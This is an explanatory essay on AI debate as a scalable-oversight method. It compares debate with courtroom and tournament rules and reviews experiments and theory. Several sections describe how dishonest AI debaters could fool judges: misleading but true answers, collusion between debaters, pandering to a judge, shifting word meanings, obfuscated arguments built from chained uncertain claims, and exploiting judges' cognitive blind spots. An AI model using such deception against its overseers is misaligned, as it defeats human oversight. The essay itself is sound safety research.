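Debates can be repeated thousands of times, but Irving and colleagues noted that repetition does not change optimal play in a zero-sum game, even if the players remember earlier rounds. The divorcing couple could cooperate because being open left them with more money to share. In AI debate, Alice has no shared gain to offer Bob in return for honesty. She can't threaten to punish him in the next debate either, because she will already be trying her hardest to beat him.

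This argument treats each debate as a separate game. Lawyers also have a reputation with trial judges, who may stop trusting a lawyer who has misled them. If the judge in an AI debate remembered Alice's lies and trusted her less afterward, lying would make her less likely to win later debates. This would deter her only if training rewarded her for results over many debates.

Reputation is also harder to use in self-play, because Alice and Bob are copies of the same model. A record of lying applies to both, so it gives the judge no reason to prefer one to the other. The judge could trust both less, but that would not put the liar at a disadvantage. Reputation might work better between models from different developers, but using them would give up the equal skill that self-play provides.

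Even the human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment had little opportunity to build a reputation during a debate, because participants couldn't see who the others were until it was over and they had filled in a feedback form. This kept judges focused on the arguments, but it also removed the concern for reputation that helps restrain lawyers.

### Punishing every detected lie

Developers have a large advantage over prosecutors because they can penalise every lie they detect, without having to persuade a jury or choose which cases are worth the expense. The penalty can also work on an AI debater that doesn't fear it, because training can change the debater's behaviour directly.

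Developers can also look for lies after a debate has finished. Suppose they audit one debate in ten, find every lie in the debates they audit, and impose a penalty worth five wins as well as taking away the victory. Even if opponents never notice anything, a liar gets an average of

0.7 × 0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.13,

compared with 0.4 for honest play. Occasional audits could therefore do much of the work that licences and prison sentences are supposed to do in court.

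But auditors have to be able to recognise a lie. They can check a quotation or rerun a calculation, yet developers want AI debate mainly for questions whose answers they can't check. Penalising detected lies also doesn't reduce the reward for undetected ones. Training might teach debaters to give literally true but misleading answers, as Bronston did, or to hide a false step in an obfuscated argument. Audits on easy questions could make this worse if a debater learned to tell which questions nobody could check.

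Larger penalties can also encourage debaters to collude. If an exposed liar loses five extra points and nobody gains them, the game is no longer zero-sum, so two debaters who meet repeatedly could both benefit by ignoring each other's lies. Irving and colleagues feared similar collusion if both sides were rewarded for appearing honest. Developers could prevent this by giving the five points to the opponent, but that would create a large reward for convincing a judge that an honest opponent had lied. Human debaters sometimes managed to do this even without a bonus.

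Honest mistakes are the strongest reason to keep penalties moderate. Suppose an honest debater has a 40% chance of winning and is considering another claim that is probably true, but there is a 3% chance that it is wrong and the opponent will expose it. If exposure only means losing the debate, the claim is worth making if it would otherwise raise the chance of winning by more than about one percentage point. If exposure also brings a penalty worth five wins, the claim would have to add about 17 points. Debaters would then have reason to leave out many useful claims, and honest debaters in the hidden-story debates already hurt judges by leaving out important evidence.

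Courts treat mistakes more leniently than lies. Perjury requires that the witness did not believe the statement. Under Rule 11, a lawyer normally has 21 days to withdraw a challenged filing before the opponent can ask the court for sanctions. Neither rule transfers easily to AI debate. A judge often can't tell what a debater believed, and if debaters could withdraw false claims without penalty after a challenge, they could try out lies and keep the ones that went unchallenged. A safer withdrawal rule would reduce the penalty only for debaters who corrected themselves before the opponent objected.

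Michael and colleagues expect strict penalties for exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve. The calculation supports this if better debaters make fewer honest mistakes. If the chance of an exposed mistake fell from 3% to 0.1% and the penalty stayed at five wins, a claim would need to add only about half a percentage point to an honest debater's chance of winning to be worth including.

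## Tournament rules: assigned sides and unanswered arguments

Debate tournaments also punish false evidence, regardless of what the speaker believed. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual*, a student who changes a quotation so that the author's conclusion is significantly different, for example by deleting a "not", loses the round and is disqualified from the tournament. The same penalty applies to "non-existent" evidence, which includes invented sources and real ones that the student can't produce when an opponent asks. A student who finds the source within 20 minutes may avoid disqualification but still loses the round. Students are also responsible for evidence that someone else gave them, even if they copied a fake quotation in good faith.

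Authors often describe a view in order to reject it. Under another tournament rule, a student who quotes such a description as the author's own opinion loses the round. In an AI debate with verified quotations, the software would certify the same quotation as verbatim, and the opponent would have to quote the next sentence to show that the author rejects the view.

During a round, a student can formally accuse an opponent of using altered or non-existent evidence. The judge stops the debate and examines the evidence, and if there was no violation, the accuser loses. This discourages false accusations, which would be a serious problem in AI debate if lying carried large penalties. But the rule deters debaters less when they are already losing. A debater with a 90% chance of winning gains from an accusation only if the judge is more than 90% likely to agree, while a debater with a 10% chance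 needs only a likelihood above 10%. An AI debate with graded scores could fix this by scoring a failed accusation lower than an ordinary loss.

### Who chooses the side

According to Smelko and Smelko's *Debate 101* (2013), a textbook on policy debate, a tournament has four to eight rounds, and teams switch sides after each round. In Public Forum, a coin toss before each round decides which side each team argues.

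Assigning sides gives every side an advocate, but it also means that a debater's position is no evidence that the position is correct. In the 2018 design, debaters choose their own answers, and those answers matter most because a trained system can give its answer without holding a debate. Two debaters who both choose Alaska as the best vacation destination may agree, but tournament opponents can't.

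Debaters in the 2018 design can also say that they don't know. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. For example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob could beat her by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Developers would notice if pleading ignorance always won, because debate would then be useless, but they might not notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too rarely. With assigned sides, the judge hears two confident cases even when nobody knows the answer.

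However, a free choice lets a debater pick the answer the judge already likes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four language models on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The researchers recorded each model's usual view, described a judge whose outlook conflicted with it, and asked which side the model would rather defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched without the description of the judge.

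The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show that a model would give up a true answer to please a judge. The models also had no training in winning debates. On a factual question, a debater who panders to the judge risks meeting an opponent who can prove the judge wrong. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that debaters who choose their own sides will come to favour the truth on questions where such proof is hard to find.

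Tournament debaters also adapt to their judges, but they can't choose their conclusion, only how they argue for it. In a contest run by the Reagan Foundation, judges take the role of the average American voter and lower the scores of students who use debate terminology. Smelko and Smelko advise the partner who isn't speaking to watch the judge. Avoiding jargon probably helps a judge follow the argument, but adopting the judge's opinion doesn't. AI developers could have their debaters choose answers before learning anything about the judge, though debaters trained with the same judge for thousands of debates would learn that judge's tastes anyway.

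The winner of the Public Forum toss may pick a speaking position instead of a side, and AI experiments suggest that speaking order matters. When the debaters in the 2025 experiment took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. In the 2018 digit game with six pixels, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. Making the liar commit to a numeral at the start reduced the gap to three points (90.4% and 87.4%). Another remedy is to have both debaters write at the same time, as Michael and colleagues did for opening statements.

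### Unanswered arguments

Tournament judges normally treat an unanswered, or "dropped", argument as conceded. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, an undated handout for tournament judges, tells them to accept a dropped argument as true even if they disagree with it. This keeps a judge's own opinions out of the decision, but it means a false claim can win a round because the other side ran out of time.

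Suppose one team makes ten arguments in the time its opponents need to answer six. Even if all six answers succeed, four arguments remain unanswered. To win on these, the team must still repeat them in its later speeches and show that they outweigh whatever the opponents have established. Sensible opponents will also leave the four weakest arguments until last, but they have to guess which those are. Smelko and Smelko advise a team that is winning only one argument to make it "the most important argument in the round".

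The order of speeches in policy debate makes the problem worse. The side opposing the resolution gives an eight-minute speech and then, after a cross-examination, a five-minute one. The other side then has five minutes to answer 13 minutes of argument. Smelko and Smelko call this reply the most difficult speech, and warn that a team that leaves a major argument unanswered in it will very probably lose.

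Debaters responded by talking faster, a practice known as "spreading". Faster delivery became more standard in the late 1980s, according to the encyclopedia article *Policy debate*. Smelko and Smelko describe the best national competitors as having become "argument making machines" more than persuaders. Speaking two thirds faster would let the team in the example answer all ten arguments. Each team gains by speeding up, but if both do, one makes about 17 arguments and the other answers ten, leaving seven unanswered instead of four.

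A length limit stops AI debaters from winning by speed, but they can still make many short claims. In the 750 characters that Michael and colleagues allowed per speech, a debater could make 15 claims of 50 characters each. If a false claim takes one line to make and a paragraph to refute, equal limits favour the liar under the tournament rule that unanswered arguments stand.

### When one flaw is enough

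Irving and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite rule, under which a debater wins by showing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments. If Alice makes ten arguments and Bob has time to answer six, he still needs to refute only one, so adding weak arguments makes it easier for him to win.

Short debates about long arguments depend on the one-flaw rule. Under the tournament rule, if Bob challenged one step of a million-step computation, he would concede the other 999,999. Under the one-flaw rule, his silence about those steps is very weak evidence that they are correct, since he had no need to attack them. The judge may therefore learn who won without learning which of Alice's other claims were true.

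Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find the rule unintuitive. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. The judge may still want to side with Bob because of the powerful point. They suggested giving judges explicit instructions about such cases.

The rule is also hard on honest debaters who make mistakes. If an honest case has 50 steps and each has an independent 2% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one flaw is

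1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

So an opponent who can find any flaw would defeat about 64% of honest cases, even though many of the answers may be right. To lower that to 10%, the debater would need an error rate of about 0.2% per step.

The liar's case also has a flaw, so both sides may be able to expose one. If the judge tosses a coin when that happens, the honest debater wins the 36% of debates in which the honest case is flawless and half of the rest, or about 68% in total. That is better than chance, but much worse than the honest debater would do under the rule if honest debaters never made mistakes.

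Irving and colleagues offered a partial solution for arguments that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. Debaters would state their confidence in each point, and an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. A debater who gives 98% for each of 50 points should expect about one to be wrong, so one error is not evidence of overconfidence. Four errors would be good evidence, because a well-calibrated debater would make four or more only about 2% of the time. But finding four errors takes longer than finding one, so the debate loses some of the brevity that the one-flaw rule was supposed to provide. The opponent could instead argue that 98% was too high for a particular point, but the judge might find that hard to assess.

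Stating confidence in each point helps most when the points support the conclusion separately, as when several witnesses identify the same person. It helps less when each step depends on the one before, because an honest debater who is 98% confident in each of 50 steps would have to admit to only about 36% confidence in the whole chain. Irving and colleagues thought that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments could show whether such debates work.

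### Students in place of AI systems

Michael and colleagues hired students from the New York University debate team. All had at least a year of competitive experience and had learned to argue either side, which suited an experiment with assigned answers. The judges' 84% accuracy is more impressive because practised debaters defended the false answers. The researchers ranked debaters separately on correct and incorrect answers, so a student who often had to defend false ones could still aim for the top of a leaderboard.

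The experiment used tournament debaters but didn't judge them by tournament rules, so its results don't support those rules. Judges didn't have to accept an argument just because the other side left it unanswered, and they could tell the debaters what they still needed to prove.

AI models may also differ from students who regularly switch sides in how well they argue against their own views. In the 2025 experiment, all four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they already held. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. But when another model compared individual arguments without knowing who had made them, it rated those that contradicted the debater's views as clearer and more relevant. The evidence is also weak because the judge picked the same position in about 85% of repeated debates on each question, regardless of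 who defended it.

In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues propose collecting competition transcripts, along with the evidence and the judges' decisions and reasons, so that researchers can model how people judge debates and where their biases lie. These records would be valuable for studying persuasion but risky as training data, because an AI judge trained on the judges' decisions might learn to accept a falsehood because nobody had answered it.

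### Letting the debaters agree

Some researchers have relaxed the requirement that debaters oppose each other. *When does debate help a weak judge* describes an experiment in which the critic chooses its own stance after reasoning about the question. A commenter objected that this sounded like "a scaffolded grader", not adversarial debate, and the person who replied conceded that it wasn't adversarial.

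Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) went further in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* and asked the two AI systems to settle their disagreement together. They borrowed the idea from human mediation, in which a mediator helps people agree instead of deciding who is right.

They gave two models, which they call consultants, difficult multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests. They kept 620 cases in which the consultants had independently chosen different answers, one of which was correct. In each turn, both consultants looked for the "crux", the specific premise or step behind their disagreement. They then reconsidered their confidence and either kept their answer or adopted the other's. The exchange ended when they agreed, or after five turns. In the debate version, each consultant had to keep defending its original answer. A weaker model then read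 the exchange and chose an answer.

The results below are averages over the three tests and two weak judges. In the "independent arguments" condition, the judge read a case from each consultant, but the consultants didn't respond to each other.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
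| Independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Joint resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Joint resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, judge and test. Debate did badly even compared with tossing a coin between the two answers, which would be right half the time. Judges were less accurate when the consultants attacked each other's arguments than when the judges just read both cases.

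Joint resolution did better than debate, but that doesn't show it is a good way to supervise AI systems. Always accepting the first answer of the better consultant in each pair would have worked slightly better overall. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, independent arguments also beat joint resolution. GPT-4o was very easily swayed. It switched from a wrong answer to the right one in half of its recorded moves, but from the right answer to a wrong one in 36%.

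The judges also rarely had a disagreement to settle, because the consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. That judge's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the consultants had agreed on the right answer. With the first pair of consultants, Jiang and colleagues found that joint resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judge, but about three points worse for the stronger ones.

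Jiang and colleagues assume that their consultants are generally honest and follow instructions, so a consultant with the wrong answer has made a mistake and has no reason to deceive. They argue that a dishonest model would be a similar problem for both methods, but they didn't test this, and the near-automatic acceptance of shared answers suggests that joint resolution would be more vulnerable. If a dishonest consultant persuades an honest one to change its answer, nobody is left to object, whereas a debater has to keep objecting to win. Training could make this worse if it rewarded agreement, because two systems can agree on a false answer as easily as on a true one.

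## Cross-examining copies of a debater: OpenAI's physics debates

Lawyers cross-examine witnesses, and tournament debaters question each other between speeches. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI decided that AI debate needed tougher questioning than either, after watching people evade challenges to their arguments in debates about physics. They wanted rules that would let a layperson get correct answers from experts who disagreed, since the same rules might then reward an AI system for correct answers. They pointed out that paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and incorrect answers.

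### Debates about floating ice

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the right answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one.

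The team had also tried debates about hidden texts, but chose physics partly because it involves concepts the judges don't understand. They ran into trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could easily explain why. A court would welcome the video as evidence, but Barnes and colleagues wanted to test explanations, and they did not expect debate to work when the experts had only observations.

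In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers, but the workers rushed. Clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could talk to the debaters didn't get reliable results either. The team then wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the team changed the rules.

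Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. When asked whether uneven density in the ice would affect the water level, one debater asked what "varying" meant and then added a new question. Others got the judge to accept a misleading breakdown of the problem, after which each of their claims could be true and still lead to the wrong answer.

The team responded with a structured format in which each side made two to four short claims, the other side objected, and the next round covered only one of the disputed objections. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest disagreement. The format made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but they could still shift the meaning of their words.

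For example, one debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the trapped air. Once the air has gone, the ice alone displaces more water, but the ice and air together don't, and the water spills over only if their total displacement increases. The debater could mean the ice alone when the opponent denied that the displacement increased, and both when the opponent denied that the water would spill over. An honest debater could try to explain the trick in the 250 characters allowed, but this didn't work reliably.

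### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and colleagues' remedy was to let debaters cross-examine earlier versions of each other. In the iceberg debate, it would work like this.

1. Alice writes her argument, and the software saves a copy of her as she is at that moment.
2. Bob asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. The copy hasn't seen Bob's objections and doesn't know which part of the argument the debate will turn to.
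3. If the copy says that it means only the ice, Bob attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If it says that it means the ice and the air, he attacks the claim that the displacement increases.
4. If Alice later switches to the other meaning, Bob shows the judge what the copy said.

Alice can either settle on one meaning at the start, so that Bob knows where her argument fails, or risk giving answers that conflict. If the copy refuses to answer, Bob can rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge the evasion. The judge doesn't watch the questioning, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

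A courtroom witness has one continuous memory. By the time of cross-examination, she has usually gone over her testimony with the lawyer who called her, and she can often guess the rest of the questions from the first few. The closest thing courts have to a saved copy is a deposition, in which a witness answers questions under oath before the trial. If her story changes, the opposing lawyer can read the old answer to the jury. But a deposition covers only what someone thought to ask at the time, whereas a saved copy can answer new questions. A copy of Whiteside saved when he first spoke to his lawyer would have kept saying that he never saw a gun, even after Whiteside himself wanted to say he had seen something "metallic".

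This is an advantage over courts, and it is easy to do with language models because developers only have to run the same model again without the later messages.

In theory, cross-examination also extends the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge can't read such a proof, and a debater who summarises part of it can be vague. But Bob can ask copies of Alice for any single digit of the part she has summarised. This in effect commits Alice to one unwritten proof, because the copies can't confer and will contradict one another unless she worked out the whole proof in advance.

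There is less practical evidence. Barnes and colleagues said that the rule seemed to help and gave several examples, but they couldn't copy their human debaters. Instead, when a debater gave an answer that the opponent hadn't expected, the two could go back to the point in question and replay the debate from there, which required a lot of good faith. The researchers also proposed teams of two, in which a partner who had left the room would answer from the debater's notes, but they hadn't tested this.

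Honest debaters have something to fear from the rule too. Bob may put the same question to a copy about ten times and choose which answer to show. If an honest debater's copy gives a careless answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one in ten tries is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

Showing the judge all ten answers would help, but the judge would have to read more. An honest debater who notices her own mistake in the third round will also contradict the copy from the first round, much as Justice Stevens's honest witness may remember a detail late. Barnes and colleagues worried that training might be unstable, because each debater benefits from agreeing with its own copies but also from surprising an opponent that is itself a copy.

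### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The next problem appeared when Beth Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, it had to squirt equally far from each, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer using Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure. She was fairly certain that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. Since she was both debaters, each already knew everything the other knew, so questioning would not have helped.

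At the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can often create this situation on purpose. They named it the obfuscated argument problem.

A version of their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Standard tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have factored it. Alice claims that it is prime. If she is wrong, its smaller factor lies below its square root, so she splits that range in two and says that neither part contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about one part, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, so he has to guess. Alice splits the part he picks, and he guesses again. After 20 splits, the chance that he has guessed right every time is about one in a million, and it takes roughly a thousand splits to reach a single number that the judge can test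 by division. In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could trace the error because he knew the true counts.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that factoring is hard and that his failure to find a factor therefore means little. But the same thing can be done with almost any claim. To defend a false conclusion F, Alice picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

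- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false, so exactly one of the two claims is wrong. Alice then defends each claim in the same way. For A, she picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims both that B implies A and that, if B implies A, then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these is wrong, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which.

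As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying, and the results looked much like honest arguments. Honest arguments were also long, and one had about 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If only one of a false argument's 1,024 claims is false, a judge who checks one claim at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error that distinguishes it from an honest argument.

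Cross-examination exposes what a debater meant or knew, so it doesn't solve this problem, because Alice isn't hiding anything about the flaw. Her copies all give the same answers. Inspecting her network wouldn't show where the error is either, since she doesn't know. Bob might ask whether the argument is really how she reached her conclusion, but an honest expert could fail that test. Physicists often see an answer because they have solved many similar problems, and then have to construct a separate argument for a layperson who hasn't.

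### What a court does with an argument it can't follow

A court can reject an argument that nobody has refuted. If a plaintiff's case depends on a calculation that jurors can't follow and that leaves them unconvinced, the plaintiff hasn't met the burden of proof and loses. The judge can also keep the jury from hearing the calculation at all. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, whoever calls an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

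The OpenAI rules had the opposite default. The judge assumed that Alice's argument was correct unless Bob could show a flaw in it, which is why a dishonest Alice could win by obfuscating. Simply reversing the default would let a dishonest Bob defeat every long, honest argument by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Courts accept this problem to some extent, and plaintiffs with true but complicated claims sometimes lose.

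A trial judge who can't follow an expert's calculation can also look outside the case and ask whether other experts use the method and how often it goes wrong. Developers could similarly measure a debater's error rate on questions with known answers, but a debater that had learned to write obfuscated arguments might use them only on questions nobody could check.

### Writing out every step

Alice can't hide an error in the unwritten parts of an argument if she has to write out all of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) works out what this would guarantee. As in the earlier circuit example, the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. "Doubly-efficient" means that neither the honest debater nor the judge needs much computing power. If solving the problem takes T steps, honest debating takes time proportional to T log T, which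 is only slightly more. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, because any error appears in the written argument and an honest Bob has time to read all of it.

People often disagree about whether a step is right, so the method has to handle steps with uncertain outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves students' learning, and Alice must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, she states the share of people who would call it flawed, say 75%. The debaters then use a random number between 0 and 1 to decide whether to treat the study as flawed.

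Either debater would gain from rigging that number, so they use copies to prevent it. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a number, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the sum is 1.33 and the result is 0.33, which is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. Neither copy has seen the other's number, so neither can steer the result. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks a sample of people about that one study.

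The sample would have to be very large. Even if the argument doesn't magnify errors in such percentages, the published rules require the judge to measure the figure to within about a sixth of a percentage point, which takes roughly 20 million human judgements by the paper's formula. This number is a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and theorists rarely try to make such constants small.

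The guarantee also covers only arguments that small errors can't overturn. For example, a few miscounted answers barely change a survey's average, but a single one reverses a conclusion that depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even.

Writing everything out is the most restrictive condition. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested something similar, and the reply was that it would work only for arguments short enough to write down in terms a judge could understand. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why many arguments may fail this test. An AI system's own reasoning can be short while a version a person could check is far too long for the system to produce. Writing everything out also gives up the 2018 game's shortcut of following a single path through an enormous argument.

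### Making the doubter give odds

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the single path but changed what each debater has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins.

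Bob gives each of Alice's 1,024 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. That implies about one expected error, which is enough for him to reject her conclusion. To beat him, Alice has to find a claim on which he is clearly wrong, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she says a particular claim deserves 100%, she will probably be right, but Bob was off by only a tenth of a percentage point. Her ignorance of the flaw used to protect her, but under these rules it makes her lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

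An honest Alice with 1,024 true claims would lose in the same way, because Bob could again give each claim a 99.9% probability and she would struggle to show that he was wrong. She needs a "stable" argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. If she has written a large computer program, she might supply enough tests that the program is still probably correct even if Bob has some doubt about each test. She will lose even when her conclusion is true if every argument she can find for it is unstable.

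This is close to the burden of proof in court, since the side making the claim loses when nobody can tell whether its argument is sound. Developers lose some correct answers, but they don't have to accept false ones that nobody can refute. The other requirements Irving lists are compactness and Alice's ability to answer the smaller claims correctly. Bob's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and he may have to adapt his strategy to how Alice argues.

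The first version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the paper's co-authors later found and corrected the error. Experts can evidently miss a faulty step even when nobody is trying to hide it.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed rules under which Bob can win by showing that an argument is fragile. These rules cover the same class of problems with a stronger guarantee, which applies to each question individually, and Bob's honest strategy works whatever Alice does. However, the debate has to be repeated many times. Suppose each claim rests on 99 smaller ones, through five levels, and at each level Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim if there is one. The full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom level. A single debate reaches a false one with probability 1/4^5, or one in 1,024, so Bob would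 need about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of finding one.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules could do substantially better on these problems if those rules treat human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no knowledge of how people reach them. All earlier theoretical work on debate had treated judgement this way. Doing substantially better will therefore require assumptions about how people judge, which are harder to state mathematically.

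### Whether later experiments met the problem

Michael and colleagues did not list obfuscated arguments among the main causes of error in their debates about hidden stories. But those debates gave liars little opportunity to obfuscate, because an honest debater who doubted a claim could look it up in the story. Barnes, by contrast, could reread her Bernoulli argument as often as she liked and still not find the flaw. Michael and colleagues warned that on other questions, the best arguments on both sides might be too complex for the judge, leading to a stalemate.

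Their sample was also small for this purpose. If obfuscation had caused 5% of wrong verdicts, a review of 25 such verdicts would have included no example of it about 28% of the time. Irving has similarly complained that the oversight experiments since 2020 have lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. He wants new human experiments and sets of questions designed to bring it out.

Without such tests, developers would be assuming that the rules of the debate avoid obfuscated arguments. This is one of the main assumptions in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained with debate is safe.

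The original finding also needs more testing, because the same small group built the arguments and failed to find the flaws in them. One reader asked whether Barnes and Christiano had tested whether other experts could find the mistakes in the false physics arguments. Nobody had done so systematically. If outside physicists found the flaws quickly, the problem would look more like a shortage of skilled opponents, which better AI debaters might fix.

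## Human judges facing debaters more capable than themselves

An obfuscated argument works because neither debater can find its flaw. A debater who understood people well enough might win without one. Even if the opponent found and explained the flaw in its argument, the judge might still find the argument more convincing than the explanation. Jurors have some protection from this because the lawyers trying to persuade them have only human abilities.

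### What lawyers and jurors have in common

A lawyer knows more than the jurors about the law and the case, but doesn't think much faster than they do. She may spend months on a closing argument and test it on a few mock jurors, but she has to deliver it at speaking pace and can't test a thousand versions on copies of the actual jury and keep the best one.

Jurors also understand much of what a trial is about as well as the lawyers do. If the prosecution says that a man killed his business partner for the insurance money, jurors already understand the motive, and they can judge how likely it is that he bought the policy a week before the death by chance. They have met most of an advocate's tricks before, from salespeople and politicians. Exclusion rules keep out some arguments that jurors tend to misjudge, but those rules developed in response to what human lawyers tried.

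A debater more capable than people might mislead a judge in a way nobody has used before. The judge would not recognise the trick, and no rule would exclude it. Common sense about motives would also be little help in a debate about a protein or an operating system.

Thinking like the lawyers before them only partly protects judges, though. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* cites research in which even trained judges showed anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to the first number or explanation they hear. Human lawyers can already exploit this. AI debaters might find many more such weaknesses, faster than anyone could write rules against them.

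### When truth and persuasion come apart

AI debate depends on the assumption that, as debaters improve, the best way to win becomes making valid arguments for true conclusions. In *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, his summary of a conversation with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, Eli Tyre looked for other contests where something similar holds.

Public discussion is a discouraging example, because simple false ideas often beat complicated true ones. Tyre gives the example of the minimum wage. The case for it takes a few sentences, while the objection from supply and demand might take a slim textbook. Economists still disagree about minimum wages, but the same pattern appears in other subjects. A long explanation also gives a dishonest opponent more steps to attack. One commenter replied that long arguments are more likely to contain a mistake, so judges should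 be warier of them. That is true on average, but it doesn't help an honest debater whose correct explanation is long.

Competitive markets look more promising, but competition doesn't protect buyers who misjudge what they will enjoy. A shop that charges too much loses customers to a rival, much as a debater who argues badly gives the opponent an opening, and this pushes prices towards the cost of production. But if a lollipop costs 20 cents to make and gives people 10 cents' worth of pleasure, and they always expect 30 cents' worth, they will keep buying it at 20 cents however fiercely sellers compete.

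Competition between debaters makes their arguments more persuasive to the judge. It makes the arguments more truthful only where the judge finds truth more persuasive than falsehood, and a skilled enough debater will exploit any difference between what is true and what persuades the judge.

This is a good reason not to treat debate as a guarantee of truth. It doesn't establish how often debate would fail, and Tyre, who had spent only a few minutes on the question, allowed that the bad cases might be too rare to matter. But a liar doesn't need them to be common. Suppose a judge would wrongly accept 5% of the false arguments available on a question. A liar who picks an argument at random succeeds one time in 20. A liar who can choose among 20 independent arguments, and can tell which ones will work, has a usable argument with probability

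1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has the same concern. In the abstract of a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), he warns that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many debates, but debaters can exploit systematic ones.

### How persuasive AI systems are

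*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement so far. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.

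The human debaters moved people's views 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching brought no statistically significant improvement.

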